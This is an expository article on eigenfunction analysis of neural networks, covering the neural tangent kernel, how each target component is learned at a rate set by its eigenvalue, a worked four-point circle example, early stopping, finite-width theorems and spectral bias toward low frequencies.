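# Eigenfunction analysis of neural networks: which parts of a target are learned, and in what order

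## Background: networks as functions, kernels and eigenfunctions

Eigenfunction analysis describes what a neural network learns by splitting the target, the function the network should compute, into components and following each one separately. The components come from a mathematical operator built from the network and its data. In the simplest setting they do not interact during training, so one can study a list of numbers instead of millions of parameters to find which parts of the target the network learns, in what order, and from how many examples. Most of the mathematics is older than deep learning (its central theorem dates from 1909). Its use for neural networks grew rapidly from 2018, when researchers found that training defines a suitable operator.

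### How a training step spreads from one input to another

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$, for example the pixels of an image, and a long vector of adjustable parameters $\theta$. The training data consist of $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_i=f^*(x_i)$, where $f^*$ is the target function. The residual $r(x)=f(x;\theta)-f^*(x)$ is the difference between the network's current output and the target. Training on squared loss means making

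$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)^2$$

small, and gradient descent does so by repeated steps $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, with a small learning rate $\eta$. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this procedure is hidden, since anyone can record every weight and every gradient. The obstacle to a theory, on their account, is complexity: the parameters interact nonlinearly and in enormous numbers. One way round it is to stop tracking the parameters and to track the outputs.

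Take a single step on one training input $x$. The parameters move by $-\eta\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$. The output at some other input $x'$ then moves too, because it depends on the same parameters, and to first order it moves by $-\eta\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$. Everything about the pair of inputs sits in the inner product

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

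This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that measures how similarly a learner treats them. As Rasmussen and Williams explain in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), the kernel encodes the basic assumption of supervised learning, that inputs close to each other probably have similar target values, and so it determines which training points influence a prediction. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\ell^2)$, which decreases with distance. The NTK follows from the network's architecture and parameters instead of being chosen by hand.

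A large NTK value between two inputs means that a training step on one of them moves the output on the other. Because the value also grows with the length of the gradients, *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) normalizes it. If the parameters change just enough to shift the output at $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the output at $x'$ shifts by $\varepsilon\,K(x,x')/K(x,x)$. When that ratio is close to 1, a small training step on $x$ shifts both outputs by nearly the same amount. A ratio of zero means the step has no first-order effect at $x'$. Charpiat and colleagues studied this question because they wanted to explain a result from a network they had trained to align satellite images with building maps. The training labels were themselves badly aligned, yet three rounds of training and re-aligning reduced the median error from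 18 pixels to 3.5. They explain that the network averages label noise over inputs that are similar in this sense.

The empirical NTK is the NTK of a finite network at a given moment of training. Anyone with the network can compute it, and it depends on the random starting parameters and on the training so far. Theorists often work with an idealised version, the limit as the network's width (the number of units in a hidden layer) goes to infinity, where the randomness averages out. For a network with several outputs, the kernel assigns a small matrix to each pair of inputs, but a single output is enough to explain the ideas.

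### The operator and its eigenfunctions

A gradient step on the whole training set moves the output at $x$ by $-\eta$ times the average of $K(x,x_i)\,r(x_i)$ over the $n$ examples. The same averaging makes sense for the distribution $\rho$ from which the inputs come, and for any function $g$ in place of the residual:

$$(Tg)(x)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[K(x,s)\,g(s)\big].$$

This is the integral operator of the kernel. It takes a function $g$ and returns a blurred copy, whose value at $x$ is an average of $g$ that gives the most weight to the inputs most similar to $x$. Blurring changes the shape of most functions, but it only rescales an eigenfunction $\phi$, so that $T\phi=\lambda\phi$, where the factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The NTK has no negative eigenvalues, because averaging $g(x)K(x,s)g(s)$ over independent $x$ and $s$ gives the squared length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\nabla_\theta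 f(x)]$.

Mercer's theorem states that, under mild conditions, these eigenfunctions contain the whole kernel. It is enough that the kernel is continuous and the inputs fill a closed and bounded region. One can then choose the eigenfunctions so that each has mean square 1 under $\rho$ and the product of any two different ones averages to zero, and

$$K(x,x')=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

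The target splits along the same functions:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_i c_i\,\phi_i(x),\qquad c_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[f^*(x)\,\phi_i(x)\big].$$

The target coefficient $c_i$ is the amount of eigenfunction $i$ in the function to be learned. The squares $c_i^2$ add up to the mean square of the target, so each one measures how much of the target lies in one component. If some eigenvalues are zero, the target may also have a part that $T$ sends to zero, and gradient descent with that kernel never reduces the error in that part.

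The eigenfunctions depend on both the kernel and the data distribution, which is why Rasmussen and Williams define them "with respect to" a measure. For the squared exponential kernel, the eigenfunctions are waves if the inputs are spread evenly over all of space. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, they are Hermite polynomials (a standard family, mutually orthogonal under a Gaussian weight) multiplied by a decaying factor. The target does not affect them. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, note that in the infinite-width limit the operator depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the starting parameters and the distribution of the inputs. An easy task and a hard one on the same inputs therefore have the same eigenfunctions at the start of training and differ only in the coefficients $c_i$.

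### Four points on a circle

A case small enough to do by hand has four inputs, equally spaced round a circle. Suppose the kernel is 3 between a point and itself, 1 between neighbours and 0 between opposite points. The table of all its values, the kernel matrix, is

$$\mathbf{K}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&1\\1&3&1&0\\0&1&3&1\\1&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If this kernel is an NTK, a training step that raises the output at the first point by 0.3 also raises it by 0.1 at each neighbour and does not change it at the opposite point.

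A function on four points is a list of four numbers, and the eigenfunctions are the lists that the matrix only rescales. The constant list is an eigenfunction with factor 5, since every row of the matrix adds up to 5. For $(1,1,-1,-1)$ the first row gives $3+1-0-1=3$, the second also gives 3, and the last two give $-3$, so the matrix multiplies this list by 3. For the alternating list $(1,-1,1,-1)$ the first row gives $3-1+0-1=1$ and the others give $-1$, $1$ and $-1$, so the factor is 1. A fourth list, $(1,-1,-1,1)$, completes the set, also with factor 3.

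Now let the labels be $(3,1,1,-1)$. Each list has mean square 1, so its target coefficient is the average of its products with the labels. For the constant list, this average is $(3+1+1-1)/4=1$.

| Pattern | Matrix eigenvalue | Operator eigenvalue (matrix value ÷ 4) | Target coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
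| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The labels are the sum of the constant pattern, the two-and-two pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and the alternating pattern. Their mean square is $(9+1+1+1)/4=3$, which matches the sum of the squared coefficients. The table divides by 4 because the operator averages over the points, while the matrix sums over them. Multiplying the labels by the matrix gives $(9,7,3,1)$, which is 5 times the constant part plus 3 times the two-and-two part plus 1 times the alternating part. A gradient step applies the same multiplication to the residual, so components with larger eigenvalues shrink faster in training.

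Two patterns have eigenvalue 3, and so does any mixture of them, such as $(1,0,-1,0)$. When eigenvalues coincide, the kernel determines only the space that their eigenfunctions span, and the choice of individual eigenfunctions within that space is a convention.

The example also shows that the eigenfunctions depend on the data as well as the kernel. If we remove the fourth point and leave the kernel unchanged, the largest eigenvalue on the remaining three points is $3+\sqrt2\approx4.41$, and its pattern is $(1,\sqrt2,1)$. The constant pattern is no longer an eigenfunction, because the middle point has two neighbours and each end point has only one.

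### What a training set leaves out

Strictly, the four lists are eigenvectors of a matrix. They describe how the kernel acts on a sample, while an eigenfunction has a value at every possible input. In the standard account, given by Rasmussen and Williams, the matrix eigenvalue divided by $n$ estimates the operator's eigenvalue and converges to it as the sample grows. For a given sample, the larger eigenvalues should be estimated more accurately than the smaller ones. The Nyström method extends an eigenvector to a new input by multiplying each of its values by the kernel between the new input and the corresponding sample point, averaging these products over the sample, and dividing by the estimated eigenvalue.

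The circle example shows how eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on a sample can differ from those on the full input distribution. The kernel $K=1.25+1.5\cos\gamma+0.25\cos2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the angle between two inputs, has the values 3, 1 and 0 at angles of 0, 90 and 180 degrees. If the inputs fill the circle evenly, with $\vartheta$ for the position of an input and the four original points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the constant function still has eigenvalue 1.25. The two-and-two pattern is a sample of $\cos\vartheta+\sin\vartheta$, which still has eigenvalue 0.75. The alternating pattern is a sample of $\cos2\vartheta$, whose eigenvalue over the full circle is 0.125, half the value on the four points. The full circle also has the eigenfunction $\sin2\vartheta$, with eigenvalue 0.125, which does not appear in the sample because it is zero at all four points. The targets $1+\cos\vartheta+\sin\vartheta+\cos2\vartheta+c\sin2\vartheta$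 therefore produce the labels $(3,1,1,-1)$ for every value of $c$, so training on these four points cannot distinguish them.

So results about eigenvectors describe training error, while describing performance on new inputs requires the eigenfunctions. Several early theorems about the order of learning covered only training error. Bowman and Montúfar set out to extend them to the whole input space, for wide networks and up to a limited training time.

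### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that change

The analysis so far treats $K$ as fixed, but $K$ is defined by gradients that depend on $\theta$, which changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, the initial NTK becomes the same for every random draw of the parameters and stays constant during training. This result assumes the usual scaling of the weights and a smooth enough activation function. Each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes still alter the output. Kernel ridge regression fits the data with a fixed kernel and a penalty on complexity. If the infinitely wide network is trained to the end on squared loss, its prediction, averaged over the random draws, matches that of kernel ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero.

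They also trained networks of finite width. Over 200 steps, the NTK of a network with 500 units per layer grew visibly, while at 10,000 units it hardly changed. When they trained networks on four points of the unit circle, with ten random starts for each width, the spread of the learned functions was close to the infinite-width prediction even at a width of 50. This is encouraging, but four points on a circle are a very easy test.

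Training in which the NTK hardly changes is the fixed-kernel regime. Many papers call it lazy, a term from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They argued that the real cause is the scale of the model's output, not its width. When the output of almost any differentiable model is multiplied by a large factor and its initial output is kept near zero, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the data, so the gradients stay nearly constant. With a small factor, the parameters have to move further. Simon and colleagues repeated one of the 2018 paper's experiments with a single network of 200 hidden units, trained to imitate a network with three. The weights grew and clustered around the three directions relevant to the task when the output multiplier was 0.1, but barely moved when it was 30, although the loss fell.

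In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the NTK and the hidden representations change substantially during training. Charpiat and colleagues show that, for networks without shared weights, the NTK is a weighted sum of products of hidden activations at the two inputs, so changing the representations generally changes the kernel. The lazy and feature-learning regimes form a continuum. To measure where a network lies on it, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports the relative change in the kernel from the start to the end of training. In the lazy regime, this change is inversely proportional to the output multiplier times the square root of the width.

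Chizat and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial, likewise suggests that wide networks in the rich regime describe practical networks better than the NTK limit does. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) stays close to the fixed-kernel regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition of features under which they evolve even in lazy training. Whether or not one accepts that definition, eigenfunction analysis depends on how much the kernel changes, which can be measured.

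With a fixed kernel, the opening question can be stated exactly: given $K$ and $\rho$, which of the coefficients $c_i$ does training recover, after how much time, and from how many examples? If the kernel changes during training, the initial eigenfunctions are no longer enough to answer it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel in the rich regime as evolving toward the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. We then also need to ask how the eigenfunctions change, and whether those of the trained network reveal what it has learned.

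## Why each eigenfunction is learned at its own speed

With a fixed kernel, the component of the error along each eigenfunction shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to that eigenfunction's eigenvalue. Each step in deriving this result relies on an assumption that may not hold in real training.

### From the chain rule to an exponential

Gradient descent moves in separate steps, but the algebra is simpler for gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously with velocity $-\nabla_\theta L$. For the squared loss this velocity is

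$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at an input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$. The target stays where it is, so the residual changes at the same rate:

$$\frac{dr(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

This is the continuous-time form of the rule for a full gradient step. It holds for any network, as long as $K$ is the empirical NTK at that moment. On the training inputs, the residual is a list $\mathbf r$ of $n$ numbers, and the equation becomes $d\mathbf r/dt=-\tfrac1n\mathbf K\mathbf r$, so every entry of $\mathbf r$ affects how the others change.

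In the eigenbasis the system separates. Take an eigenvector $u_j$ of $\mathbf K/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ and mean square 1, and let $a_j$ be the average of $r(x_i)\,u_j(x_i)$ over the training set, which is the amount of $u_j$ in the residual. If the kernel is constant then so is $u_j$, and $a_j$ changes only because $\mathbf r$ does. Since the matrix is symmetric, averaging $u_j$ against $\tfrac1n\mathbf K\mathbf r$ gives $\lambda_j a_j$. Therefore

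$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=-\lambda_j a_j,\qquad a_j(t)=e^{-\lambda_j t}\,a_j(0).$$

No other component appears in the equation. If the network's output starts at zero, then $a_j(0)=-c_j$, and by time $t$ the network has learned the amount $c_j(1-e^{-\lambda_j t})$. With unlimited data, the average over the sample becomes an average over $\rho$, and the same argument gives this law for the eigenfunctions of $T$.

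| Assumption | Step where it enters | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on the whole training set | The parameters move along minus the gradient | An optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient separately replaces $K$ with a different kernel |
| Small steps | Continuous motion replaces separate steps | The factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ changes, and second-order effects on the output matter |
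| Squared loss | The residual multiplies $\nabla_\theta f$ | Another loss puts a different function of the output there, which usually couples the components |
| Constant kernel | $u_j$ stays the same while $\mathbf r$ changes | Error can move from one component to another |
| Many examples | An average over $\rho$ replaces the average over the sample | The law covers only the training points |

In the four-point example, the operator eigenvalues are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. If time is measured in units of four, the learning rates become the matrix eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1. If a network starts at zero and trains on the labels $(3,1,1,-1)$, then at time 1 the fraction left to learn is $e^{-5}$ (0.7%) for the constant pattern, $e^{-3}$ (5%) for the two-and-two pattern and $e^{-1}$ (37%) for the alternating pattern. The four outputs are then about $2.58$, $1.31$, $0.68$ and $-0.59$. The second output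 has overshot its label of 1 because the alternating pattern, which lowers that output, is not yet fully learned. So the error at a single input can grow for a while even though the error in every component is falling.

Jacot and colleagues tested the law on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They computed the leading eigenvectors of a very wide network's NTK and set the target to the network's initial output plus half of the second eigenvector. According to the law, the output should then move to the target in a straight line, with the remaining distance decaying exponentially. They trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer. The outputs of wider networks stayed closer to the line and to the predicted decay curve. The narrower networks converged faster, which they suggest may be because their kernels grew during training.

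### Why a larger step size does not rescue the slow components

A single step of size $\eta$ multiplies $a_j$ by $1-\eta\lambda_j$, so after $k$ steps

$$a_j(k)=(1-\eta\lambda_j)^k\,a_j(0).$$

When $\eta\lambda_j$ is small this is close to $e^{-\lambda_j\eta k}$. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, gives both forms for models that are linear in their trainable parameters, where the kernel is exactly constant. A component shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda_j$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, which means $\eta<2/\lambda_j$. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, $\eta<2/\lambda_1$. (Dolean's lemma also allows $\eta=2/\lambda_1$, but at that value the top component just changes sign at every step.)

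For the four points, the limit is 0.4 in the same units as before. One step multiplies the error in each pattern by the following factor.

| Step size | Constant (eigenvalue 5) | Two-and-two (3) | Alternating (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At a step size of 0.5, the alternating pattern's error halves at each step, but the constant pattern's error grows to 58 times its original size after ten steps. The best compromise is a step size of 1/3, which leaves every pattern with at most two thirds of its error after each step. In general, the best step size leaves at most a fraction $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ of each pattern's error per step, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, so the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$.

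The row for 1/3 also shows a small exception to the usual order. The two-and-two pattern disappears in one step, before the constant pattern, which overshoots. This cannot happen when the step size is at most $1/\lambda_1$.

The ratios are much worse on real data. For the MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457, whose eigenfunction is almost constant, and a second of 0.00108. The largest stable step size is therefore about 44, and at that size the second component would still lose less than 5% of its error per step. When they gave the network's bias terms ten times more weight, the gap between these two eigenvalues became about ten times bigger, which made training harder.

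Closing the gap requires a different kernel or a different optimiser. Dolean changed the kernel for one-dimensional regression by multiplying each ReLU feature (a function that is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly) by a weight that vanishes outside a small interval. At the same model size, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds from 190,000 to 4.5. When the loss used the function's derivatives, as it does in solving differential equations, an imbalance remained, and training also needed a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient.

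### Two meanings of "first"

A claim that a network learns one component before another can refer to relative error or to loss. The relative error in component $j$ is $e^{-\lambda_j t}$, which does not depend on the target at all. The mean squared error also depends on how much of each component the target contains:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)^2=\sum_j c_j^2\,e^{-2\lambda_j t}.$$

At the start of training, component $j$ reduces this sum at the rate $2\lambda_j c_j^2$. A component with a small eigenvalue but a large coefficient can therefore account for most of the early drop in loss.

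Suppose the labels on the four points are $(6,-2,4,-4)$. The constant and two-and-two patterns still have coefficient 1, but the alternating pattern now has coefficient 4.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Coefficient | Fraction learned by time 0.1 | Squared error removed by time 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 1 | 39% | 0.63 |
| Two-and-two | 3 | 1 | 26% | 0.45 |
| Alternating | 1 | 4 | 10% | 2.90 |

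By time 0.1 the network has learned only a tenth of the alternating pattern, but that tenth accounts for almost three quarters of the fall in loss. Someone watching only the loss curve might wrongly conclude that the network learned the alternating pattern first.

If "learned" means that the absolute error has fallen below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the time needed is $\ln(|c_j|/\varepsilon)/\lambda_j$. This time grows only logarithmically with the size of the coefficient but is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue usually matters more. For a tolerance of 0.01, raising the alternating pattern's coefficient from 1 to 4 increases its time from 4.6 to 6.0, while the constant pattern needs 0.9.

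An experiment in Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, supports this. They trained a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 inputs spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a sum of polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 4, for which the NTK eigenvalue falls as the degree rises. With equal coefficients, the error reached zero first for degree 1, then for degree 2, and last for degree 4. The order stayed the same when they gave the higher degrees larger coefficients.

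The coefficients do affect how long the whole training takes. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the discrete form of the loss formula to explain why networks fit randomly assigned labels more slowly than true ones. On the same inputs, the two sets of labels differ only in their coefficients. On two classes of MNIST digits and on two classes of CIFAR photographs, true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. They also tested the worst case, in which the labels equal the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and training was slow, as the formula implies. Their proof that a two-layer network follows the formula requires an impractically large width, which grows at least as the seventh power of the number of examples.

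### Early stopping and label noise

If training stops at time $t$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of each component with eigenvalue $\lambda$. This is nearly all of a component with $\lambda=10/t$, 63% of one with $\lambda=1/t$, and 1% of one with $\lambda=0.01/t$. Early stopping therefore filters the components, with a soft cutoff around $\lambda=1/t$. Kernel ridge regression with penalty $\delta$ applies a similar filter on the training set, where it fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ of each component.

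Jacot and colleagues offered this as a reason to stop early, because components with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. However, independent label noise is equally strong in every component. If each label has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise contributes an expected squared coefficient of $\sigma^2/n$ to each eigenvector. The target's strength usually does vary across components. When most of the target lies in the top components, a small-eigenvalue component contains little besides noise, so leaving it unlearned loses almost none of the target.

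The trade-off is easy to compute for the four points. Let the clean target be the constant pattern plus the two-and-two pattern, each with coefficient 1, and give each label noise of variance 1, so that each pattern receives noise of variance 0.25. Measured against the clean labels, the expected squared error is

$$\sum_j\Big[c_j^2\,e^{-2\lambda_j t}+0.25\,\big(1-e^{-\lambda_j t}\big)^2\Big].$$

The part containing $c_j^2$ comes from target not yet learned, and the other part comes from noise already fitted. The sum starts at 2, falls to 0.56 near time 0.35, and then rises to 1, when the network has reproduced all the noise.

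If the clean target is the alternating pattern alone, the error starts at 1, falls to a minimum of 0.88, and ends at 1. When the error is lowest, the network has learned only 18% of the target. Early stopping helps in proportion to how well the target lines up with the top eigenvectors, and the stopping time alone cannot separate signal from noise in the same component.

Measurements by Arora and colleagues support both premises for simple image tasks, because true labels lined up with the top eigenvectors and random ones did not. They also proved a bound on test error that grows with $\mathbf y^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf y$, where $\mathbf y$ is the list of labels and $\mathbf H$ the kernel matrix. In the eigenbasis, this quantity is the sum of the squared label coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue, so noise in the slow components dominates it. When they replaced a growing share of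 the labels with random ones and trained to convergence, the quantity rose along with the test error. They did not test early stopping, so their evidence shows that fitting the slow components does harm, but not how much of that harm a well-chosen stopping time would avoid.

### What holds for networks of finite width

The exponential law is exact only if the kernel is exactly constant. Cao and colleagues proved a version for finite two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. The inputs lie on a unit sphere and may follow any distribution there, and the labels lie between $-1$ and 1. Let $P_k$ pick out the part of a list of training values that lies along the top $k$ eigenfunctions, evaluated at the training points. After $s$ steps, with high probability,

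$$\|P_k\,\mathbf r_s\|\;\le\;2\,(1-\lambda_k)^s\,\|P_k\,\mathbf y\|+\varepsilon,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over the training set. Up to constants and logarithms, the conditions are these:

- The number of examples $n$ is at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the larger of $1/(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})^2$ and $M^4k^2$, where $M$ bounds the size of the top $k$ eigenfunctions. The cutoff $k$ must not split a group of equal eigenvalues.
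- The width is at least a polynomial in $s$, $1/\lambda_k$ and $1/\varepsilon$.
- A small multiplier, of order $\varepsilon$, scales the network's output, so that the initial output hardly matters.
- The step size is of the order of 1 divided by the width and by the square of that multiplier.

The theorem's only assumption about the target is that its labels are bounded. The required width depends on $\lambda_k$, the smallest eigenvalue among the top components, so a network too narrow to fit all its data can still learn those components. The theorem gives a single upper bound for the top components as a group, set by the slowest of them. This guarantees that they converge at least that fast, but does not by itself prove that the remaining components are slower.

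In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the errors fell at close to exponential rates, although the curves oscillated heavily late in training and the researchers smoothed them before plotting. For targets that mixed many degrees, some errors rose before they fell. The researchers attribute this to components they were not tracking.

The results above concern the training points. In the circle example, under the unlimited-data law, the error in $\sin2\vartheta$ decays as $e^{-0.125t}$, but training on the four points never reduces it.

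Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, derived an exact formula for such discrepancies. Let $T_s$ be the operator that training actually applies at time $s$, which averages over the sample and uses the kernel of that moment. Then the residual over the whole input space is

$$r_t=e^{-Tt}\,r_0+\int_0^t e^{-T(t-s)}\,(T-T_s)\,r_s\,ds.$$

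The term $e^{-Tt}r_0$ is the ideal law, in which each eigenfunction decays at its own rate. The integral adds up all departures from this law, whether they come from a finite sample or a changing kernel. The factor $e^{-T(t-s)}$ damps each departure after it occurs, most strongly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, so the law is most reliable for the components that the network learns first. If the departures $(T-T_s)r_s$ never exceed a size $d$, they can shift component $i$ by at most $d\,(1-e^{-\lambda_i t})/\lambda_i$. With $d=0.01$, the shift is at most 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 1, but it can approach 1 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, which is enough to obscure a component of ordinary size.

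From this formula Bowman and Montúfar proved that shallow networks with smooth activations follow the law on new inputs, provided the examples greatly outnumber the parameters. Modern networks often have the opposite proportion. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar removed that condition and extended the result to deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Up to a stopping time $\tau$ chosen in advance, the part of the residual along the top $k$ eigenfunctions stays within

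$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_k t}}{\lambda_k}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

of the ideal law, if the width is at least of order $\tau^4/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of examples at least of order $\tau^2/\varepsilon^2$. For a given $\tau$, width and sample size can grow in step, whereas the usual proofs need the width to grow as a power of the sample size.

The improvement comes from counting the network's effective dimensions instead of its parameters. At the start of training, the Fisher information matrix (the average outer product of the gradient with itself) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the NTK operator, and only a few of them are large. Small parameter changes in most directions therefore barely change the function, so the sample only has to be large compared with the number of directions that noticeably change it.

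The sizes these theorems require are still far from those used in practice. To learn every component with an eigenvalue of 0.1 or more to a squared error of 0.1, the later result requires about ten billion units per layer and a hundred million examples, ignoring constants. Bowman and Montúfar calculate that the theorem of Cao and colleagues needs a width of at least $\lambda_k^{-14}$, or $10^{14}$ here. These conditions are sufficient, and experiments with 4,096 units showed the expected order.

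The stopping time is a more serious restriction. A component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes about $1/\lambda$ time to learn, so the guarantee ends before the network learns the components with the smallest eigenvalues. The proof also assumes gradient flow and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Bowman and Montúfar cite evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, and their analysis does not cover that stage.

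## Eigenfunctions on symmetric inputs: why low frequencies usually come first

The eigenvalues determine the order of learning, but to interpret that order we need to know what the eigenfunctions look like. Around the time the NTK appeared, experimenters noticed that networks fit the slow variation in a target before the fast variation. When the inputs are symmetric, for example spread evenly around a circle, we can work out the eigenfunctions by hand, and they largely explain this observation.

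### Tracking frequencies during training

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, to fit a sum of ten sine waves of a single input between 0 and 1. The waves had random phases and frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and the target was sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. During training, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each frequency by the target's. The low frequencies reached the target's amplitude first. The order stayed the same when the target's amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, as the exponential law predicts.

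They called the effect spectral bias. Xu and colleagues reported the same tendency in 2019 under the name "frequency principle".

Rahaman and colleagues also took a network that had already learned its target and moved its parameters a small distance in random directions. They found that the high frequencies in the output degraded much more than the low ones, and concluded that parameters have to be finely tuned to each other to express a high frequency.

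A full Fourier transform takes too much computation on real images, so the test on MNIST was indirect. It added a wave, $\beta\sin(k\|x\|)$, to the 0/1 labels of two classes of digits, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Low-frequency waves worsened the best validation score, while high-frequency waves hardly affected it because the network learned the true labels early and fitted the wave later. This agrees with the synthetic experiment, but a wave in the length of the image is only one of many possible meanings of "frequency" in 784 dimensions.

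*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* bases its explanation on the shape of a ReLU network's output, which consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The Fourier transform of such a function falls off as a power of the frequency, and so does that of its gradient with respect to the parameters. For a pure wave of frequency $k$ on a line, an appendix to the paper shows that the error can change at a rate of at most order $1/k$. To predict the actual rate, we need the eigenvalues.

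### The circle

Put the inputs on a circle, spread evenly, and suppose that the kernel depends only on the angle $\gamma$ between two inputs. Rotating both inputs then changes nothing. Applied to a wave, the operator $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(\gamma)\cos\big(k(\vartheta-\gamma)\big)\,d\gamma=\lambda_k\cos k\vartheta,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(\gamma)\cos k\gamma\,d\gamma.$$

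This follows from expanding the cosine into $\cos k\vartheta\cos k\gamma+\sin k\vartheta\sin k\gamma$. The second term integrates to zero because the kernel has the same value at $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. The same steps work for $\sin k\vartheta$. So the eigenfunctions are the Fourier waves, whatever the kernel. The kernel determines only the eigenvalues, and nothing so far favours low frequencies.

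Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains. The gradient of the output with respect to one hidden unit's weights is proportional to the input if the unit is active, and zero if it is not. The kernel is therefore the inner product of the two inputs, $\cos\gamma$, times the fraction of units that are active on both. For random weights this fraction is

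$$h(\gamma)=\frac{\pi-|\gamma|}{2\pi}=\frac14+\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big(\cos\gamma+\frac{\cos3\gamma}{9}+\frac{\cos5\gamma}{25}+\dots\Big).$$

It falls linearly from one half, when the inputs coincide, to zero, when they are opposite. Its Fourier series contains a constant and the odd frequencies. Multiplying by $\cos\gamma$ shifts each frequency up and down by one, so the constant becomes frequency 1 and the odd frequencies become even ones. No term has frequency 3, 5, 7 or any higher odd number, so those eigenvalues are exactly zero.

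A single hidden unit without a bias term already lacks the odd frequencies above 1. Its output is $\max(0,t)=t/2+|t|/2$, where $t$ is a wave of frequency 1 in the input angle $\vartheta$. The term $t/2$ has frequency 1, and $|t|/2$ repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units can therefore produce $\cos3\vartheta$, however many are added.

When Basri and colleagues trained the first layer of a bias-free network on odd frequencies of 3 and above, the error hardly fell. They also fixed the first layer at random weights and fitted the output weights of 2,000 hidden units to 51 samples of $\cos3\vartheta$. This network used even frequencies to match every sample but was badly wrong between samples, because the samples did not determine the function, as in the four-point example.

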